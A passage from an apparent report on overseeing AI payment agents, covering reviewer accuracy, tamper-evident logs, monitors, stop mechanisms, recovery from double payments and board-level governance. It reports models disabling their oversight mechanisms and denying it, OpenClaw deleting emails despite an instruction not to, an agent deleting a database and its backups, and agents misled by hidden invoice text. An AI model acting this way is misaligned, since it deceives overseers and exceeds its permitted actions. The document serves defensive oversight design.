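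All these figures probably overstate how many errors the clerks would catch. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Only 1 in 100 of the firm's payments is wrong, and people are more likely to miss rare faults. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command in a session, and they approved 86% of these commands. At that rate, the clerks would approve 8.6 of the 10 wrong payments. The testers judged different requests, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how far the share of errors caught could fall. Clerks who expect few problems would probably also refuse fewer than 140 good payments.

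### Faster checking and false confidence

A better display can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants used a standard display of the agent's steps for some answers and a new display for others. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence.

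Participants took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the standard one. They judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two answers out of 48. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

The green check marks may explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. In an earlier round with 12 other people, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy slightly better for the summary than for the log, the opposite pattern, perhaps because their summaries were based on accurate records.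 Both studies are small, but together they give the firm a good reason not to let the payments agent fill in its own check marks.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught a defect, even without a new display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed all the supplied checks. Participants had been warned that those checks covered only basic functions, but they missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

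Participants did more checking than the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but often not the kind that could expose the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to work out a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have come to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

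A clerk can fail in the same way by reading every line of a duplicate invoice but not comparing it with earlier ones. The approval screen should therefore show the clerk why the rules selected the payment and which check would confirm whether it is valid. If a supplier's account number has changed, that check could be a call to the supplier on the phone number already on file.

Knowledge of the work also mattered. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the result supports choosing reviewers who know invoices well over those who know the agent software.

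### Testing reviewers with planted faults

The experiments used volunteers, programmers and paid testers, so the firm has to measure its own clerks. The most direct way is to plant wrong payments in the queue and count how many the clerks refuse. The control plane must block a planted payment even if a clerk approves it. Anthropic's test was safe because it changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

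Planted payments should look like real ones and contain a mix of errors, such as duplicates, changed account numbers and charges for goods that never arrived. In the programming experiment, the share of participants who caught a defect ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. A firm that planted only easy errors would overestimate how well its clerks catch them. Firms should also plant errors at different times of day to see whether clerks catch fewer in the afternoon.

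The firm would have to run this test for a long time to get a precise result. If the clerks catch 6 of 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but planting 100 errors at one a day would take 100 working days. Planting 20 a day would be quicker, but clerks would then expect errors and check more carefully than they normally do. Bainbridge also warned that people stop trusting a system if somebody artificially raises its failure rate.

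Clerks should see their results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done after three tasks, and the share of defects caught rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. Participants' checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent. Some of the gain may have come from practice. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that a single yearly exercise would do little. If the firm uses the results to assign blame, clerks may protect themselves by refusing anything unusual.

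### Decision times, refusals and second readers

Decision times are easier to collect than test results because the control plane already records them. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. If a clerk approves 40 payments in a row at three seconds each, the clerk isn't reading them. A slow decision is weaker evidence of careful review, since the clerk may have been studying the wrong document or away from the desk. Requiring a minimum time would only lead people to wait before clicking.

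Counting keystrokes or mouse movements is less useful. In the same experiment, typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the participants who caught a defect from those who missed it. But those who caught one spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

The firm should compare a clerk's refusal rate with the rate it expects. With 4 wrong payments among the 80 in the queue, a perfect reviewer would refuse 5%. If a clerk refuses nothing for a week, about 20 wrong payments have gone through. A clerk who refuses 5% may still be refusing good payments and approving wrong ones, so a colleague should check each refusal before the firm tells the supplier. These checks also show how many good payments the clerk refuses, which *Beyond Accuracy* recommends tracking separately from missed errors. Nobody rechecks approved payments this way,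 so the firm learns about missed errors only from planted faults, audits and complaints.

A second clerk can catch wrong payments that the first one misses. If each clerk independently approves 24.2% of wrong payments, both will approve only about 6% of them (0.242 × 0.242). If either clerk can refuse a payment, 0.2 wrong payments a day would get through from the queue of 80, instead of 1. Mistaken refusals would rise from 11 to 20, and reviewing time would double.

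However, the clerks' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. They see the same screen and may fall for the same trick, and a second clerk who sees that a colleague has approved the payment may rely on that approval. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that the automated check had let through, so the commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

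The firm can make the readers more independent by hiding the first reader's decision from the second and giving them different evidence. One clerk could compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record while the other confirms the account number with the supplier. This is expensive, so it is best suited to very large payments and changes to bank details.

When two clerks review the same random sample, the firm can also estimate how many errors both missed, using the same capture–recapture method it used to count its agents. Suppose one clerk finds 30 wrong payments, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, and the clerks found 36 between them, so both missed about 4. If the clerks tend to miss the same type of error, the true number is higher. The quickest way to check is to plant errors of that type and see whether the clerks find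 them.

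## Monitoring agents, stopping them and repairing damage

Under the firm's rules, 900 of the agent's 1,000 daily payments go out without a clerk seeing them, and about 4 of those are wrong. Clerks also approve some of the wrong payments they do see. The firm can catch these errors only by checking what the agent has done, and it needs a good record to do that and, if necessary, to stop the agent and get the money back.

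### What a useful record contains

Suppose an auditor asks in May why the agent paid a supplier $8,000 in March. An entry that reads "payment sent, 10:42" doesn't help. A useful entry contains:

- the agent and its version, and whoever started the request
- the exact amount, account number and invoice
- the rule that applied and the decision
- any approval, with the approver's name and what they approved
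- the bank's reply
- a reference number that also appears in the other systems' logs

According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a draft internet standard requires an agent's audit record to name the action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum requirement would show that the agent had made a payment, but not to whom. The rules for an action also change, so Oswal and Cadeddu keep every old version of its definition and link each log entry to the version in force at the time.

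Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no record of one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the reference number is missing and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. To confirm its claim, the firm would need evidence that it had recorded every external email the agent sent and that each one had a valid approval.

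The payments firm would face the same difficulty if it told its auditor that a person had approved every payment above $10,000. To support that claim, it would need the control plane's log, the approval record and the bank statement to match.

### Why the agent must not write its own record

If an agent keeps its own log, the mistake or attack that causes a bad payment can also cause a false log entry. The control plane should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

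The model's stated reasoning is even weaker evidence. A model can write "I confirmed the account number with the supplier" without having contacted anyone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites experiments in which models disabled the mechanisms overseeing them and denied it when questioned. The reasoning can still give investigators a lead, such as the email that contained the new account number, but they must check the recorded tool calls to find out whether the agent opened that email and what it did next.

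People can alter logs too. One protection is a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing a single digit of the data produces a different fingerprint. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's fingerprint covers its number, its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry 500 = hash(fingerprint of entry 499, 500, contents of entry 500)

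Suppose somebody changes the amount in entry 500 from $80,000 to $8,000. The entry's stored fingerprint no longer matches its contents. If they replace that fingerprint with a new one, entry 501's fingerprint no longer matches, because it was calculated using the old one. To hide the change, they must recalculate the fingerprint of every later entry.

Somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite it and its fingerprints. The firm should send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every day, or save it in storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten log then won't match the saved fingerprint. Digital signatures show which key signed an entry, but they don't remove the need for an outside copy. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both their database and their signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only somebody with an earlier copy could prove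 the change.

An unaltered log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that protects the events it records but explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches it. If the agent pays without going through the control plane, the log will have no entry for that payment and no gap in its numbering. The firm can detect this by checking that every payment on the bank statement has a log entry and that every logged payment appears on the statement. If the bank lists 1,003 payments and the log lists 1,000, at least three payments bypassed the control plane.

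### Fixed alerts, random samples and AI monitors

A complete record is of little use if nobody looks at it. The firm can search it in three ways:

| Method | What it is good at | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed alerts | Checking every payment at once for known warning signs | Faults that nobody wrote an alert for |
| Random samples | Estimating how common faults are, including unexpected ones | Rare faults |
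| AI monitors | Reading invoices and emails in context | Faults that the monitoring model also fails to recognise |

An alert could warn a clerk when the agent pays out more than $400,000 in an hour, about twice the normal amount. Some failures develop too gradually to trigger such an alert. Perez describes agents that drift from their task in small steps that each seem reasonable. In one study he cites, a simple monitor that looked for this pattern flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. The firm should also set alerts for trends, such as a steady rise in payments just below $10,000.

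Random samples can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. If a share p of the agent's payments is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen payments are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, the firm sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 300 payments contains no faults, a reviewer can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, because at a 1% fault rate a sample that size would be faultless only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The same reasoning gives the 3/n rule of thumb, in which the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/n after n payments without a fault.

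Even with a rate below 1%, up to 9 of the 900 payments that no clerk sees could be wrong each day. With the actual 4 wrong payments a day, a sample of 300 payments would contain no wrong ones about 26% of the time.

A clean sample is even weaker evidence against a rare disaster. Suppose one invoice in 50,000 contains hidden text that gets the agent to pay a dishonest supplier repeatedly, up to the daily cap of $2 million. The agent handles 250,000 invoices a year, so this would happen about five times and could cost $10 million, compared with $3.75 million for the 2,500 ordinary wrong payments. A sample of 300 payments has only about a 0.6% chance of including one of these invoices. To show that they are rarer than one in 50,000, the firm would have to check 150,000 payments and find none. Even then, the check would cover only past payments, and a fraudster could invent a new trick the next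 day. The firm has to limit such losses with caps and permissions because sampling cannot rule them out.

AI monitors can check every payment and detect problems such as goods on an invoice that don't match the order. Independent tests in 2026 found weaknesses in such monitors. Even a fairly good monitor produces many false alarms when faults are rare. If it flags 3 of the 4 wrong payments and 2% of the 896 good ones, clerks get about 21 alerts a day, about 18 of them false. They may start dismissing alerts as readily as they approve payments. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also be misled by the same hidden text.

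An AI monitor is therefore better for flagging payments that people should review than for confirming that payments are safe. The firm should keep checking a sample of the payments that the monitor passed to learn what it misses.

### The agent that kept deleting emails

Noticing a fault helps only if somebody can then stop the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the personal assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent began deleting emails anyway, and she could not stop it.

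Yue tried to use her phone to stop the agent, but it carried on. She wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini, where she ended the agent's processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue attributes the incident to the size of her real inbox. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version. Yue said that this process, called compaction, had removed her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she calls relying on that test a "rookie mistake" in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). The AI-generated summary in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) instead describes the agent as ignoring her commands. Yue's account is more specific, but it is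 her own reconstruction, and she said that she hadn't worked out everything.

Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise is no safeguard, because a later compaction could remove it as well.

Yan sees the case as another example of an instruction that nothing enforced. It also shows that a person may step in too late. Yue finally stopped the agent by ending its process, which left nothing to carry out the model's output. A message telling the model to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. As Perez explains, a reliable stop therefore has to act on the program that runs the model or on its credentials.

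### Who may stop the agent

At the payments firm, a clerk is likely to notice a problem first, but stopping the agent may require an administrator's role. Oil refineries have faced a similar problem. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one, Perez writes.

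The firm could let every accounts payable clerk pause the agent, because a mistaken pause delays some payments, while failing to pause it when necessary could cost up to $2 million in a day. Cancelling the agent's credentials by mistake does more damage than pausing it by mistake, so the firm could reserve that power for the owner, her deputy and the security staff on duty. Whoever restarts the agent should know why it stopped.

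The control plane also has to check who is giving the order. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

### What the stop reaches

"Stop" can mean several things, and each leaves something running:

| What staff stop | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
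| The task | Work on the current invoice | The agent starts on the next invoice |
| The agent | All its tasks | Agents that it started, and any program using its credentials |
| The credentials | Every new action that needs them | Payments already on their way to the bank |
| The agents it started | Their tasks and credentials | Requests they have already sent to other companies |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design in which cancelling an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from that authority, including those of agents it started, so staff would not have to find each of those agents first. The design works only if the systems that receive the credentials check whether they are still valid.

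Staff don't always need to stop an agent completely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and finally shutting it down. If a clerk only vaguely suspects a problem, the firm could limit the agent to 10 payments an hour while somebody investigates.

The time from the first warning to the last payment matters more than how fast the stop button works. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to find an administrator, the agent, at its usual pace, makes about 40 more payments, worth around $60,000. Oswal and Cadeddu's control plane checks for a stop order before every action, so the order takes effect at the agent's next request instead of when its credential expires.

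The control plane also has to control actions already in progress. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run cancelled. In most cases, the tool was running in a separate part of the program that the cancellation did not reach.

Khan also found a problem with approval gates in five of the frameworks. If the agent requested two actions together and one needed approval, the other could go ahead while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when live models ran one of the frameworks. It did not happen in more realistic customer service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

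Khan's remedy is a gate, outside the framework, that checks each action just before it takes effect. It blocked every failure he had measured, as long as every action passed through it. He tested his own product and did not test hosted commercial platforms, so a firm that uses one should run the same test on it.

Stopping an agent abruptly can cause new problems. Perez compares agents to chemical plants, which can release dangerous material if operators cut the power in the wrong order. If an administrator cuts the connection to the bank halfway through a payment, the firm won't know whether the money went out. It would be safer to refuse new payments, let the ones in transmission finish, cancel scheduled tasks, and then withdraw the credentials and stop any helpers. If the agent is under attack, the firm may have to withdraw the credentials at once and accept that it won't know whether some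 payments went out.

### Why stops and rollbacks may fail

In *Regulating AI Agents*, the legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that emergency stops will work well for agents. They argue that an emergency stop needs a trigger specified in advance, while agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, needs a safe condition to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action. Agents may also act too fast for people to follow, and they may interact with other agents.

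Perez gives the example of an agent that sells an investor's shares faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Reversing the sales is slow and expensive. Linked systems pose another problem, because stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere.

He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agents mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while systems that caused economic or informational harm mostly lacked someone with clear authority to do so. The incidents include deepfakes and biased risk scores, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often companies fail to stop their own agents.

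The argument about triggers is the easiest to answer. A clerk can press stop because something looks odd, and the $2 million cap works whatever caused the spending. The argument about irreversible actions is harder, because a stop cannot bring back money that has already left the bank. The firm has to make sure it has time to act before the money leaves.

### Delays, stages, backups and drills

A delay gives people that time if it is long enough:

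delay > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

Suppose the firm compares payments with invoices every hour, a clerk needs 20 minutes to investigate a mismatch, and the stop takes a minute. A delay of 30 minutes before payments go out would often be too short, but two hours would be enough. Somebody has to check the payments during the delay, since suppliers can't report a mistaken payment that hasn't reached them yet. The firm also needs a separate route for urgent payments, which a person must approve.

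Staged execution limits how much can go wrong before anyone notices. When the firm installs a new model, it could let the agent make 50 payments on the first day and check all of them before allowing more. If the new version got 10% of payments wrong, 5 wrong payments would go out instead of 100.

Backups protect the firm's own data, such as the supplier list. They need a separate credential so that they aren't lost together with the data, as happened at PocketOS. But a backup can't recall an email or reverse a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's memory, which developers can always return to an earlier point, from the outside world, which they can restore only in part.

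Restoring the agent's memory can cause new harm. If staff restore the payments agent to its nine o'clock state, it may have no record of a payment it made at ten and may make it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security study that demonstrated such double payments. The control plane should keep its own list of completed payments and refuse repeats.

Drills show whether any of this works. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, recommend borrowing a practice from software operations in which engineers cause faults on purpose, to check that safeguards "fire in practice rather than on paper". For the payments agent, a drill could go like this:

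1. A manager plants a series of harmless but suspicious test payments without warning the clerks.
2. Staff record when someone notices and when that person presses stop.
3. The manager sends another test payment through the agent and through each of its helpers. The control plane should refuse them all.
4. Staff list the payments still in progress and compare the list with the bank's.
5. A deputy restarts the agent using only the written instructions.

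People may not use a stop button even when one is available. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. According to Perez, other passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign made the difference, but a firm that only installs a stop button can lose many minutes before anyone presses it.

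### Recovering from 50 double payments

Suppose the bank's replies start to go missing at 9:00 one morning. The agent treats a missing reply as a failed payment and pays again. By 11:00, it has handled 250 invoices and paid 50 of them twice, at a cost of $75,000. For another 10, nobody knows whether the payment went through. A supplier calls to ask why it was paid twice.

| Time | What staff do |
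|---|---|
| 11:00 | The clerk who took the call pauses the agent. |
| 11:05 | An administrator confirms that the control plane refuses a test payment, then cancels scheduled tasks and stops any helpers. |
| 11:15 | The head of accounts payable asks the bank to hold or recall the double payments identified so far. |
| 11:30 | Security staff save the logs, the agent's instructions and its model version before anyone changes them. |
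| 12:00 | Two clerks compare the control plane's log with the bank's list, payment by payment. |
| 14:00 | Clerks contact the suppliers and ask for the money back or deduct it from the next invoice. |
| 15:00 | Clerks pay the day's urgent invoices by hand. |
| Next day | The firm fixes the cause and restarts the agent under tighter limits. |

Staff call the bank before the full investigation because the money may be harder to recover later. They already know of some double payments and can report the rest to the bank as they find them.

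The 10 uncertain payments are the easiest to make worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares blindly retrying after a missing reply, which creates a duplicate, with reconciliation, which treats the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence. The clerks should therefore leave these 10 invoices alone until the bank confirms what happened, even if the suppliers are waiting.

The order of repairs matters when one action depended on another. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that undoes the dependent action first. If an agent had changed a supplier's account number and then paid the supplier, the firm would try to recover the payment before restoring the old number. But the software also retries actions after errors it classifies as temporary. If the bank's reply to a payment request went missing, a retry would repeat the original mistake unless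 the bank could recognise the second request as a copy.

The permanent fix is to give each payment a unique reference number that stays the same on every attempt, so the control plane or the bank can refuse duplicates. Before restarting the agent, staff should test this by blocking the bank's replies in a test system. For the first few days, the agent could run with a lower daily cap and a clerk approving every payment.

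If 45 of the 50 suppliers return the money or accept a deduction, the firm loses $7,500 plus about a day of several people's work. If the same 50 payments had gone to a fraudster, it might have lost nearly all of the $75,000.

### Agents that help to repair harm

Much of this work is slow and repetitive, so researchers have begun to test whether agents can help with it. The field is still small. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back an agent's changes.

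*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how an agent should repair damage on a computer. The researchers first collected 1,130 judgments from people comparing pairs of repair plans. Participants tended to prefer quick plans aimed at the main problem over thorough ones that also dealt with long-term causes.

The researchers used these judgments to train a small model that picks the best of 10 plans written by a larger model. They tested it on 50 repair tasks. In one, an agent had posted a file of employee data in a public chat channel. The agent then deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the file in the right channel and told the people affected.

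Human judges compared the complete repairs. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the agent with the trained plan-picker to the same agent without it 67% of the time. The improvement was clearest when the agent was limited to 15 steps.

This result is promising, but it measures which repair people preferred, not how much damage the agent undid. The judges often disagreed about which plan was best, and their preference for quick repairs may not suit a company, whose auditors will want to know what caused the damage. The experiment also began after somebody had detected the harm, and detection is often the hardest part for the payments firm.

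Other researchers plan the repair before the agent acts. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out how to reverse an action and shows the steps to the person who has to approve the action. A clerk approving a payment could then see that the firm can deduct a mistaken payment from a supplier's next invoice, or that it has no way to recover a payment to a one-time contractor.

For the 50 double payments, a repair agent could match the log with the bank's list and draft the letters to suppliers. It should have its own identity and credentials, separate from the payments agent's, and read-only access to the payment records. A clerk should check each claim before sending it, because if the agent wrongly identified a duplicate, the firm would be asking a supplier to return money that the firm owed.

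## What senior managers can and cannot oversee

Clerks, security staff and the head of accounts payable do nearly all the work of controlling the payments agent. The chief financial officer and the board have far more authority but see almost none of the payments. The firm must therefore work out which decisions need that authority and which need someone who has read the invoice.

### Decisions that only senior managers can take

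| Decision | In the payments firm | Why it goes to the top |
|---|---|---|
| Which work is off limits to agents | No agent may run the payroll | A department that saves money with an agent is a poor judge of where to stop |
| How much loss is tolerable | $2 million in any one day, and about $1 million a year in ordinary errors | The loss falls on the whole firm |
| Who owns what | Accounts payable owns the payments agent, and purchasing owns the supplier-records agent | Neither department can give the other orders |
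| Money for review | Two reviewers instead of one | The head of accounts payable cannot create a post |
| When to halt a programme | No new finance agents while errors exceed the limit | The people who built the agents want to continue |

The board should approve the first two and hear about the rest, which executives can settle.

The value of spending on review is the easiest to estimate. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, adding a second reviewer raises the number of wrong payments stopped each day from 2.6 to 3.8. At $1,500 per payment, stopping the extra 1.2 is worth about $450,000 a year, much more than a clerk costs.

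A firm should write down the condition for halting an agent programme before the programme starts, because once the firm has spent a few million dollars on agents, someone will ask for more time.

Senior managers also need to decide who owns agents that work across departments. The consultancy BCG says the biggest source of friction in setting up a control plane is the lack of a central team with real authority. BCG sells advice on control planes and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a department rarely accepts rules from another department of the same rank.

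An AI supplier cannot make these decisions for the firm either. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the final decision on a high-impact action belongs to the organisation that bears its consequences. The model's maker may know the model best, but it doesn't know the firm's contracts, its approval chain or the supplier waiting to be paid. Wang still wants model makers to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

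Inside a company, Wang's two considerations favor different people. The board bears the consequences but knows little about any one payment, while the clerk knows the payment but bears almost none of the loss. It makes sense for the board to set the limits and for the clerk to decide individual payments within them.

### Decisions that senior managers take badly

The chief financial officer is a poor reviewer of individual payments. If she approved 20 large ones a day at five minutes each, she would spend 100 minutes on work that the manager who ordered the goods could do better. The clerks might also become less careful, because they would expect her to catch whatever they missed. The exception is a payment that is a strategic decision, such as the purchase of another company.

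Senior managers also cannot judge most technical evidence. A director who looks at a log with matching fingerprints cannot tell whether some payments bypassed it. But the director can ask the internal auditors to attempt a forbidden payment and report whether it went through, which is a result anyone can understand.

Some events are over before senior managers hear of them. The agent at PocketOS, for example, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Senior managers can influence such an event only through decisions they made months earlier, such as paying for backups in a separate account.

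### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines, animals and organisations), gave a general reason for these limits. He used "variety" for the number of different states something can be in. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many responses as the system has relevant disturbances. In its simplest form:

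number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose the payments agent can go wrong in 12 ways, each of which needs its own remedy, and the chief financial officer has three responses: leave the agent alone, tighten its limits or stop it. However she matches responses to faults, she will end up with at least 12 / 3 = 4 different outcomes, only one of which can be the one she wants. To get that outcome every time, she needs 12 responses. Her clerks come closer to that number because they can, for example, phone a supplier, look for the delivery record or ask the manager who placed the order.

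The formula assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. Stopping the agent breaks that assumption because, although the day's work is lost, it ends a run of duplicate payments or an attack by a fraudster and limits losses equally well in both cases.

How much variety a controller needs depends on the goal, so the law doesn't rule out senior oversight. An executive with a daily cap and a stop button can pursue the goal of losing no more than $2 million today, but not the goal of paying every supplier the right amount, because that takes a different response for nearly every fault.

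### Delegated supervision inside company-wide limits

Telukunta and colleagues build their CASE framework partly on Ashby's law. They state the law as an inequality about information:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H(A) measures how unpredictable the agents' behaviour is, and H(O) measures how varied the overseers' responses are. H(A | O) is the unpredictability that remains in the agents' behaviour once the overseers' response is known. The inequality H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O) fails as a test of oversight because it is true of any two variables. Its right-hand side is the information that the two share, which can never exceed the information in either. Overseers who answered every alert by tossing a coin would pass, because H(O) would be 1 bit and the shared information would be 0.

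Their second inequality carries the argument:

human variety × G ≥ agents' variety

G stands for everything that helps people oversee more with the same amount of attention, such as automatic sorting, summaries and escalating only exceptions. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to meet the condition at the busiest moment rather than on average, and to block any deployment that fails it.

The authors concede that variety is hard to measure, so this example uses the number of payments as a rough substitute. The firm's two reviewers can judge 80 payments a day with care. On an ordinary day with 1,000 payments, G has to be 12.5 (1,000 divided by 80), and on a day with 2,000 it has to be 25. The firm's rules achieve 12.5 on an ordinary day by sending only 80 payments to the reviewers, but they also let 4 of the 10 wrong payments through. If the firm halved the queue to 40, G would double,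 but the reviewers would probably stop fewer errors. The inequality can show that reviewers have too much to do, but a firm that satisfies it may still miss most of its errors.

#### How the delegation works

CASE spreads supervision across departments. Each one runs the whole cycle of review, monitoring and stopping for the agents it owns, within company-wide limits. Telukunta and colleagues take this idea from the management theorist Stafford Beer, who held that every working unit should contain the full control structure in miniature. This adds human variety, because accounts payable already has people who understand invoices, while a central team would have to understand invoices, contracts and job applications.

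An error budget connects the departments to the top. It is the number of wrong actions that the company will tolerate in a period:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of actions

If the board wants 99.75% of payments to be right, the error budget for a month of 22,000 payments is 0.0025 × 22,000 = 55 wrong payments, or about $1 million a year. As errors use up the budget, the agent loses freedom, with more of its payments going to a person. Once the budget is used up, the agent gets no new powers. The board's decision about how much loss to tolerate therefore changes what the agent may do, without any director looking at individual payments.

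The budget's weakness is that it counts only the errors somebody finds. Of the 10 wrong payments a day, the rules block 2, send 4 to clerks and let 4 through. If clerks catch 60% of the 4 they see, 5.6 wrong payments still go out each day (4 + 1.6), or about 120 a month, more than twice the budget. If the firm finds only 40 of them, it will believe it is 15 under budget. A department can therefore preserve its agent's freedom by checking less carefully for errors. To prevent this, the firm should estimate how many wrong payments went out from a random sample, drawn by someone outside the department, and count that estimate against the budget.

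#### What falls between departments

Delegation also leaves gaps between departments. Accounts payable may supervise the payments agent well, and purchasing may do the same for the supplier-records agent, while a fraudster uses one agent to mislead the other. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and 300 agents form 44,850. Departmental limits also add up, so if 20 departments each have a $2 million daily cap, the firm could lose $40 million in a day without any department exceeding its cap.

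Telukunta and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a company-wide map of which agents share data. They also warn that as a company makes agents easier to launch, it outgrows its supervision faster, so they recommend funding easier launches and supervision in the same budget round. However, none of the 22 tools they examined fully monitored how agents affect one another, and only three did so in part. Public descriptions of 35 companies' deployments showed no sign of such monitoring either, though these descriptions leave a lot out.

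Nobody has yet compared companies that use the framework with companies that don't, so we don't know whether the whole design works. Telukunta and colleagues found weaknesses in human oversight in 69% of 62 documented failures. The percentage is rough, because AI models sorted the cases and the first author settled disagreements. It suggests that oversight often fails, but it isn't evidence that delegated supervision prevents failures. There is still a good case for delegation, because the alternative is to have people judge work they don't understand. But delegation is enough only if somebody above the departments sets the total limit, watches the links between agents and checks the departments' figures.

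### Surveys of companies and their leaders

Many companies created AI committees before they had many agents to oversee. In early 2025, 56% of organisations surveyed by the research firm Futurum had a dedicated AI governance council. In the first half of 2026, 63% of 820 decision-makers at large companies told Futurum that their organisations were at least piloting agents, and 41% had agents in use. About 6% described agents that run by themselves under "governance by exception", where people get involved only when something unusual happens. That works if someone has defined what counts as unusual and software can detect it in time.

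Having a committee is weak evidence that a company controls its agents. Telukunta and colleagues cite industry surveys in which only about one company in five had a mature way of governing agents. In the Arkose Labs survey, only about a quarter of leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The surveys had different respondents, who answered different questions and rated their own companies. The results are consistent with adoption having grown faster than control, but the surveys did not test what directors know.

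A company can test that itself in ten minutes by asking each director and executive how many agents can move money, how much those agents could lose in a day, who can stop them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and when someone last tried. It should also ask how sure they are of each answer, then compare the answers with the records. A chief financial officer might be certain that the payments agent can lose at most $2 million, unaware that each of its helpers has a separate cap.

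### One fault on its way to the board

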